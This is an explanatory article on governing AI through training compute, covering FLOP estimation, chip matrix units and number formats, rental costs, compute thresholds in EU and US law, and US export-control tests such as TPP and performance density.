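# Governing AI training compute through chips and cloud providers

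## Training compute and why governments try to control it

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware it needs. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Somebody has to make, ship, house and power those chips. Governments have used this dependence mainly by restricting chip sales and by placing legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. For either approach, officials need to know how much computation a chip can do and how much a model took to train.

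### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, software feeds the model text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and the model predicts what comes next. The software compares the prediction with the real text, works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training. Developers then tune the model to follow instructions and to improve at particular skills, such as coding, in a stage called post-training.

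Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. A single multiplication or addition of numbers that can have a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.

Anyone who knows the size of an ordinary language model and the amount of text it trained on can estimate the total:

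C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four more, bringing the total to six. The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another across a long text, but this is small in large models at ordinary text lengths.

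Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked case, because Meta published details that many developers keep to themselves. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report by Meta's Llama team, the model has 405 billion parameters and went through pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is also the figure Meta gives.

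Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, send each token through only some of their parameters, so N in the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active. With 17 trillion tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times too much, and wrongly put the model above the threshold in European law.

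### From operations to chips and days

An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic and sold mainly for data centres. Some, such as Nvidia's, descend from graphics processors (GPUs) and still do other kinds of parallel work. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, describes others, such as Google's TPUs, as custom circuits for machine learning. Meta used Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

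No chip keeps up its peak speed in practice. It spends part of its time waiting for data, from its own memory or from other chips, and the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic is its utilisation. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%. At around 40%, each H100 does about 400 trillion useful operations per second, so the Llama run works out as follows:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 26 million H100-hours

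Spread over 16,000 chips, that is about 69 days, or 64 to 72 days across Meta's full range of utilisation. These figures count only computing time, and interruptions made the actual run longer. During part of the run, Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from faults in the chips' memory.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate training compute, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the utilisation. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives developers two ways to make the estimate, this one and 6ND. The two methods draw on different records, so an inspector with both sets could check one against the other.

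Training a model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B requires a cluster, meaning many chips joined by fast links (400 gigabits per second in Meta's case) so that they can train one model together. At two bytes per parameter, the model's parameters fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta had to split the model up. It divided the matrices inside each layer across the eight chips of a single server, divided the stack of layers into 16 stages, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different text, which accounts for 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Chips that share a layer have to exchange partial results mid-calculation, so Meta kept them within one server, where Nvidia's NVLink connects them. The 128 copies can tolerate more delay, but they still have to combine their corrections after every step. Each step covered about 16 million tokens and took roughly six seconds,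 and with slow links the chips would spend much of that time idle.

Export officials need a figure for the chip itself. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, to help decide which chips need a licence. It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

TPP takes bit length into account because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length leaves its TPP nearly unchanged. Rules on training compute don't adjust for precision. The European Commission counts every operation equally, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to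 8-bit arithmetic can reach the same FLOP total on the same chips in about half the time.

### Why regulators chose compute

The United States was restricting exports of AI chips to China by October 2022, before anyone had made the general case for governing AI through compute in detail. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) made that case, and much of the later literature starts from its argument.

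Governments try to control training compute partly because it matters to what AI systems can do. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Chips improve far more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. Sastry and colleagues took this spending as a sign that more compute makes AI systems more capable. They also pointed to scaling laws, which are measured patterns in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. But they acknowledged that prediction error doesn't reliably predict any particular skill, which can appear suddenly.

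The rest of the argument is that governments can control compute because it has properties that the other inputs to AI mostly lack.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a big building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Meta's 16,000 chips, at 700 watts each, would draw about 11 megawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture does not show what the computers inside a building are doing.

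Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and nobody else can use its capacity while one customer is using it. Data and algorithms are different, since anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it for free. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is also quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, but they can't measure a research team's talent in the same way. Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all of these properties and rated no other input to AI development above "medium" on any of them.

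Governments could regulate how people use AI, as they usually do with other products, but the paper argues that enforcement at that stage comes too late for the worst risks. Training takes thousands of chips, but running a single copy of the finished model takes far fewer, and thieves can copy a model once it exists. This argument is persuasive for models whose danger comes with scale. It hardly applies to small specialised models that are dangerous in one field, such as some with military uses, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also warns that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommends exempting small-scale computing.

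### Few firms make the chips

Sastry and colleagues also point out that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. A designer draws up the circuit, a fabrication plant prints it onto silicon, and a packaging plant joins the finished chip to its memory. Epoch AI reports that this supply chain still depends on a few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features.

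Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. About half were Nvidia's, and Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the computing capacity in use. (Analysts usually measure the combined capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same capacity.) Sastry and colleagues had earlier put Nvidia's share above 90%, but they counted only data-centre GPUs, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, so the two figures do not show a decline.

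This concentration gives a few governments unusual reach. A rule that binds TSMC or ASML affects almost every AI developer in the world. The main exception is Huawei, which now builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain after US controls restricted its access to TSMC. Ascend chips made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which such concentration makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter.

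### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The table shows how long a cluster like Meta's would take to reach each of the main thresholds, assuming the same 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status | Time on 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force | 18 days |
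| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents | In force | 6 months |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notify the federal government of the training run, share safety test results | Revoked January 2025 | 6 months |

Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two levels. It used nearly four times the European threshold and less than half of the Californian one.

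Under the EU's *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue in the notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, which Meta's cluster would pass in under five hours, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

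California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

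President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had used the same figure before President Trump revoked it. The order also required companies to report large clusters and placed reporting duties on cloud companies. According to Ansari, the order counted a cluster as large if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. Networking matters because chips without fast links between them are of little use for a single large training run.

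A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as methods and hardware improve. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the EU's threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The California Legislature also acknowledged, in the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation.

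All three rules rely on the developer's own compute figure, and Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical means of checking it. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25. The total also depends on which computation is included. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic text and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model (distillation), the compute that went into the parent does not count, and neither does compute for experiments that taught the researchers something but produced nothing that went into the model.

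European officials can now question developers about these figures. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those requests concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data. The AI Office can also demand further documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and seek fines for misleading answers. A developer that understated its compute would therefore have to make its chip records, token counts and model size match the false figure, though those records would still come from the developer.

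## How machine-learning circuits in ordinary processors made training cheaper

Most of an H100's training speed comes from its matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. Nvidia introduced its version, the tensor core, in 2017. According to Epoch AI's hardware data, an H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores and about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its matrix units. Chipmakers have since put similar circuits into gaming cards, phones, laptops and server processors, so a lot of hardware people buy for other purposes can now do the kind of arithmetic training needs.

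### Why a matrix unit is faster

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a grid of inputs by a grid of parameters. To produce one number in the result, a chip takes a row of the first grid and a column of the second, multiplies them pair by pair, and adds up the products. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition (a "multiply-add") per instruction. Each time, it has to fetch and decode the instruction and fetch the numbers.

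This preparation uses far more energy than the arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put the preparation at 30 picojoules per instruction and a 16-bit multiply-add at 1.5 picojoules, an overhead of 2,000%. A matrix instruction needs the same preparation but performs many multiply-adds at once, which cuts the overhead to 22%. Dally's energy figures come from an old manufacturing process, so the ratios matter more than the absolute amounts.

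The first tensor cores appeared in the V100, a data-centre chip. As Nvidia (2017) explained in its technical paper on the chip, each tensor core calculates

D = A × B + C

where all four letters stand for 4 × 4 blocks of numbers. The result has 16 numbers, and each takes four multiply-adds, so a tensor core does 64 multiply-adds in every clock cycle. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and runs at 1.53 billion cycles per second. Counting a multiply-add as two operations gives its peak speed:

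640 × 64 × 2 × (1.53 × 10^9) ≈ 125 × 10^12 operations per second

The same chip's 5,120 ordinary cores perform 15.7 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The previous model, the P100, had no matrix units and reached 10.6 trillion on the same 300 watts. On paper, the matrix units gave a twelvefold gain over the P100, but when Nvidia timed real matrix multiplications, it measured a gain of a little over nine times.

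Matrix units also move less data. If a chip did those 64 multiply-adds separately, it would fetch two numbers for each, or 128 in all. Blocks A and B contain only 32 numbers between them, and a matrix unit fetches each one once and uses it four times. Larger blocks allow more reuse. Multiplying two n × n blocks takes n^3 multiply-adds on 2n^2 numbers, so each number is used n times. Reuse saves energy because, in Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a chip's main memory takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying it takes 3.7. Reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes only 5. Nvidia's later designs therefore work on bigger blocks and keep more of the intermediate results close by.

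### What shorter numbers do to speed and memory

A computer stores a fractional number in a fixed number of bits, some for its size and the rest for its digits. With 32 bits it keeps about seven decimal digits, and with 16 bits about three. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Neural networks tolerate this loss of precision well, provided that the chip adds up the products of the inputs more precisely than it stores the inputs. The V100's tensor cores, for instance, multiplied 16-bit numbers but could keep the running totals in 32 bits.

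Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller multipliers. In Dally's data, a 16-bit floating-point multiplier occupies about a fifth of the area of a 32-bit one, so a designer can fit several in the same space, and it uses less than a third of the energy. The table shows how shorter numbers affect two chips and the memory that Llama 3.1 405B's parameters fill. Blackwell Ultra is the chip in Nvidia's B300 and GB300 products.

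| Number format | Memory for 405 billion parameters | H100 peak (trillion per second) | Blackwell Ultra peak (trillion per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 1,620 GB | 67 | 80 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 810 GB | 989 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 405 GB | about 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit, matrix units | about 228 GB | not supported | 15,000 |

The 4-bit row is slightly more than half the 8-bit row because 4-bit values also need scaling factors. Nvidia's NVFP4 format groups values into blocks of 16 and stores one 8-bit scaling factor per block, for a total of 4.5 bits per value. Blackwell Ultra runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than the usual twice, because Nvidia gave this chip extra 4-bit capacity.

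Nvidia also advertises higher figures "with sparsity". These apply only when the chip can skip parameters that developers have set to zero in a regular pattern. The speeds in the table exclude sparsity.

Between 2012 and 2023, the speed at which one Nvidia chip could run a trained model rose about a thousandfold. Dally attributed a factor of about 16 to shorter numbers and about 12.5 to more complex instructions, mainly matrix ones, but only 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. Training gained less, because it has relied on longer numbers and can rarely use sparsity. 16-bit matrix arithmetic on an H100 is about 250 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the 2012 chip.

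Short number formats are harder to use for training than for running a model, because training adds up many tiny corrections that a coarse format can round away. Nvidia's claim that NVFP4 gives results within about 1% of 8-bit accuracy applies to running models. Developers have also been slow to change formats. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used the code and technical reports of notable models to identify the format each was trained in. Epoch AI thinks developers had made most of the easy speed gains from shorter formats by 2025, and there is little room to go below 4 bits.

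### From data centres to desktops and phones

Google had matrix hardware before Nvidia. Its first TPU, from 2015, handled only 8-bit integers, and Google used it to run models. The second TPU, from May 2017, added 16-bit arithmetic and could also train models. Nvidia's V100 followed within weeks.

Gaming cards got matrix units in September 2018, when Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. Epoch AI lists the card's 16-bit peak at about 110 trillion operations per second, not far below the V100's. Games use these circuits to run small neural networks that sharpen images and generate extra frames, so gamers have helped to pay for hardware that also trains models. Nvidia (2025) says its gaming Blackwell chips have the same architecture as its data-centre ones, optimised for graphics.

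The current top desktop card of this kind is the RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025. Nvidia rates it at 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second when it keeps running totals in 16 bits, but only about 210 trillion with the 32-bit totals that training normally uses. With 32-bit totals, the RTX 3090 of 2020 reached 71 trillion and the RTX 4090 of 2022 reached 165 trillion. Speed has roughly tripled in two generations, while memory has grown from 24 to 32 gigabytes. People use all of these cards to train small models and fine-tune larger ones.

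Phones and laptops have neural units, which are small matrix processors on the same piece of silicon as the main processor. Apple's A11 chip brought one to the iPhone in September 2017, with a peak of 600 billion operations per second. By 2024, Microsoft required at least 40 trillion for any laptop sold as a "Copilot+ PC". Fifty laptops at that minimum would match the 8-bit peak of one H100. Manufacturers design neural units to run finished models on little battery power, for jobs such as transcribing speech or blurring the background of a video call. The units mostly work in low-precision number formats, and their software tools are generally designed for models already trained elsewhere.

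Intel added matrix instructions, called AMX, to its server processors in January 2023. These handle 16-bit floating-point numbers as well as 8-bit integers, so the processors can train models, and companies without AI chips may find this useful for small models. But the processors' memory supplies data far more slowly than an AI chip's, and large training runs still do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. Nvidia's DGX H100 server, for example, has two of these Intel processors and eight H100 AI chips.

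### Performance per dollar

Faster chips lower the cost of training only if their prices rise more slowly than their speed. In 2026 Epoch AI measured this for the AI chips that companies actually bought from 2023 to 2025. It took 24 models of chip, and for each quarter calculated

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

in constant 2025 dollars. TPP is the bit-adjusted speed measure from US export rules. A trend line through the 12 quarters rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, the performance that a dollar buys doubles in 1.7 years.

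The improvement was uneven. In early 2023 an H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the older A100, and the average across all purchases barely moved until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one big jump is little to base a trend on. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives an improvement of about 40% a year, towards the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

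For a longer comparison, Epoch AI set the GB300 against the P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. This ratio appears to rest on the GB300's 4-bit speed:

- P100: 9.3 trillion × 32 bits ≈ 298
- GB300 at 4 bits: 15,000 trillion × 4 bits = 60,000, or 201 times the P100
- GB300 at 16 bits: 2,500 trillion × 16 bits = 40,000, or 134 times the P100

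A developer who trains in 16 bits would therefore get about 24 times as much computing per dollar, not 37 times. GB300s made up about half of spending at the end of 2025, so counting them at their 16-bit speed would lower the last quarter's figure for all chips by nearly a fifth.

The TPP trend can also understate the fall in training costs. Because TPP adjusts for bit length, a developer who buys newer chips and also moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training gets about twice as many operations per dollar as the trend suggests.

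Epoch AI also cautions that it used peak speeds from specification sheets rather than achieved speeds. Some parts of a chip have improved much less than its matrix units. Language models calculate a lot of exponentials, for example, and the original Blackwell chip did this only about 11% faster than the H100's generation, although its 8-bit matrix speed was two and a half times as high. Another caveat is that most chips in the data have a single price for the whole period. For the chips Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. That makes Google's TPU v6e look almost six times as cost-effective as an H100, but an outside customer would pay a markup.

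An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, which is growth of roughly 32% a year. It measured 32-bit speed and so left out matrix units. The recent pace looks faster, but the two studies measure such different things that the comparison is weak evidence of a speed-up.

### What 10^25 operations cost

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP makes a convenient example. For H100s at the same 40% utilisation as in the Llama calculation, the sum is:

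10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 7 million H100-hours

The cost of the run depends heavily on how and when a developer rents the chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a one-year contract cost $2.35 per H100-hour in March 2026, which would put the run at about $16 million. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 per H100-hour at the smaller providers Runpod and Lambda, and $6.88 on demand at Amazon. At those prices, the run would cost $28 million to $48 million. Few developers would pay the highest price for thousands of chips, since large customers negotiate contracts.

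The next table repeats this calculation for five generations of Nvidia chip, all with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. The H100 and B300 prices are the cloud company Nebius's on-demand rates since 1 October, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The A100 price assumes the gap given by Akash Network, a marketplace for computing capacity, where an H100 costs 83% more per hour than an A100. The V100 price is the November 2026 median for chips from before 2020 in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, calculated from providers' posted prices.

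| Chip (year) | 16-bit peak (trillion per second) | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Price per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 328 million | 152,000 | – | – |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 56 million | 26,000 | $1.06 | $59 million |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 22 million | 10,300 | $2.46 | $55 million |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 7.0 million | 3,250 | $4.50 | $32 million |
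| B300 (2025) | 2,500 | 2.8 million | 1,300 | $9.50 | $26 million |

The largest reduction in chip-hours came between the P100 and the V100, which added matrix units. Later generations differ less in rental cost than in speed, because owners charge less for older chips. By these figures, a developer limited to A100s would pay about 70% more than one with H100s and would need three times as many chips.

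CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, has argued that using older AI chips raises costs and delays at least tenfold, largely because of the electricity they consume. That is true of P100s, which at 300 watts each would use about 98 gigawatt-hours on this run, compared with about 5 for H100s. The claim does not hold for a developer who rents A100s or V100s at 2026 prices, although keeping 26,000 V100s busy on one model would be hard, and utilisation would probably fall well below 40%.

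Cheaper chips have not steadily lowered rents either, since strong enough demand can raise the hourly price even as hardware becomes better value every year. One-year H100 contracts went for $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023, fell to about $1.70 by October 2025, and then rose to $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand for running models, especially AI agents and image and video generators, and to higher memory prices, which made new servers expensive. Later in 2026, even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

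### What a gaming card still lacks

Gaming cards are much cheaper than the H100 for the same arithmetic speed. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, according to The FPS Review, and about 4.7 of them match the 16-bit speed of one H100. Those cards would cost about $9,400, while Epoch AI puts the H100's 2025 price at $26,000. The extra money buys mostly memory and connections.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | Blackwell Ultra |
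|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals (trillion per second) | 210 | 989 | 2,500 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,792 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Fastest link to other chips, both directions (GB per second) | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |

The amount of memory on each chip determines how many chips a model must be split across. Storing the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits each requires 26 RTX 5090s, 11 H100s or three Blackwell Ultras. Training requires several times more memory, since the chips must also store corrections to the parameters and intermediate results.

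The RTX 5090 has about half of the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, but it needs less data per second because it has only a fifth of the H100's matrix speed. Its lower bandwidth is therefore less of a handicap in training than in running a large model for a single user, when the chip has to read every active parameter again for each new token.

The links between chips are the most serious obstacle. An RTX 5090 communicates through PCI Express, the ordinary connection inside a computer, rather than NVLink. When several chips share a layer, each has to exchange roughly the same volume of partial results however many chips take part. A group of RTX 5090s with the same total speed as a group of H100s would therefore do the arithmetic in the same time but take about seven times as long over each exchange. Blackwell Ultra has widened the gap by doubling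 the H100's link speed, and Nvidia connects 72 of these chips in one rack through NVLink. This doesn't affect a model that fits on one card, but with a model like Meta's, the cards would be idle much of the time. Export rules can therefore treat the two kinds of hardware differently even though their matrix units are so similar.

Over the longer run, memory in AI chips has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives doubling times of 2.3 years for speed and four years for memory size and bandwidth. Developers therefore can't turn every gain in peak speed into faster training.

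### Why the largest runs remain expensive

Better chips make a training run of fixed size cheaper, but frontier developers have mostly used them to do more computing. In Epoch AI's sales data, companies spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose 16-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing capacity they bought each quarter grew about 40-fold.

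Sastry and colleagues reported that training compute doubled every six months. If a developer kept up that pace while performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, its hardware bill for each new model would still grow about 2.7-fold annually. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, but developers can also use the saved compute to train a more capable model.

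Frontier AI training already costs far more than most companies can afford. At Nebius's H100 price, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $320 million. Epoch AI reports that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At $26,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.6 billion, excluding servers, networks, buildings and power. Where leading AI companies' spending can be broken down, chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of the total.

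## How export rules separate controlled chips from ordinary ones

US rules use numerical limits to decide which chips need an export licence. The presence of matrix units wouldn't be a workable test, because gaming cards and laptops have them too. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, published its first limits for AI chips in October 2022 and a different set a year later. Both times, Nvidia brought out new chips that fell just below the limits.

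### The 2022 test and the chips built to fit under it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. Its speed multiplied by bit length, a measure now called TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition singled out chips suited to large training clusters.

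Nvidia's A100 barely met both conditions. Its speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connection runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 far exceeded both limits. Gaming cards needed no special exemption. The RTX 4090, for example, scores more than 4,800 but communicates over PCI Express at about a tenth of the A100's link speed.

Nvidia kept its Chinese customers by selling them versions of its chips with slower links between chips. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full speed on the matrix calculations used in AI. Slower links make training somewhat slower, but a developer can recover much of the lost time by having chips calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained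 its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024.

By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips outside its controls could train AI models nearly as well as controlled chips. Its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped link speed from the test, as the National Law Review noted, and added a measure called performance density.

### TPP and performance density

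The 2023 rule kept the total processing performance (TPP) limit of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Officials use the manufacturer's advertised peak speed without sparsity, so they can classify a chip from its specification sheet.

A limit on TPP alone has an obvious weakness, which is that a buyer can get the same total from a larger number of smaller chips. The bureau added performance density to deal with this:

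performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

A small chip made with modern methods has a low total processing performance (TPP), but it can still need a licence because its performance density is high. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.

The table lists the limits for data-centre chips, taken from the regulation text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

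| Tier | TPP | Performance density | To send one to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which has 25 days to object |

The density limits force a manufacturer to use a lot of silicon for a slow chip. To avoid both tiers, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,399 must have a density below 3.2, so its die has to be at least 750 square millimetres, almost as big as the H100's. At a TPP of 4,799, the density must stay below 1.6, which takes about 3,000 square millimetres. Current lithography machines can print only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the manufacturer would have to join at least four very large dies. Only silicon with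 modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process. Switched-off circuits on a modern die do count. The density limits don't apply below a TPP of 1,600.

A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know a chip's TPP. Since January 2025 the bureau has told such factories to presume that any logic chip made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or better is an upper-tier data-centre chip. The factory can instead rely on a data sheet from a designer the bureau has approved or authorised, or show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. To use the transistor count, either the factory must package the chip outside China or an approved packaging company must package it. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.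 Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a factory can estimate it from the die's area without relying on its customer's figures.

### An H100, an H20 and an RTX 4090

The next table applies the 2023 limits to three Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published speeds. The H20 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule.

| | H100 | H20 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
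| 16-bit peak (trillion per second) | 989 | 148 | 330 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,370 | 5,280 |
| Die area (square millimetres) | 814 | 814 | 609 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Sold for data centres | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result under the 2023 limits | Upper tier | Below both tiers | Upper tier, with a consumer exception |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for the upper tier. The H20 uses the same die with most of the matrix capacity switched off, which puts its TPP 1% below 2,400 and its density just below 3.2. Nvidia also fitted two smaller data-centre chips to the limits. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 spread over the RTX 4090's large die, which keeps its density to 3.1, and the L2 has a TPP below 1,600.

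Because the rules no longer counted link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the same link speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 also has more memory bandwidth, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against the H100's 3,350. It is poor for training but good for running large models, which depends more on memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and link bandwidth.

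The RTX 4090 has a TPP above 4,800 because the bit length in the definition is that of the numbers being multiplied, not the running totals. The card's score therefore comes from its faster mode, which uses 16-bit totals. Its speed with 32-bit totals would give a TPP of only 2,640, so TPP makes the card look more useful for training than it is. The H100 and H20, by contrast, reach their full speed with 32-bit totals.

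### Chips not sold for data centres

Almost any fast modern chip is dense, so controlling chips by density alone would have caused problems for ordinary buyers. The 2023 rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. A non-data-centre chip above 4,800 can still go to China under a licence exception if the exporter has a written purchase order and notifies the bureau 25 days ahead, and the chip isn't going to a military user.

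Under the exemption, the rules can treat two versions of the same chip design differently. Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti gaming card and its L4 data-centre chip share a die design of about 295 square millimetres. The L4 has a TPP of roughly 1,940 and a density of 6.6, which places it in the upper tier. The gaming card is exempt, even though its TPP is higher, at roughly 2,570.

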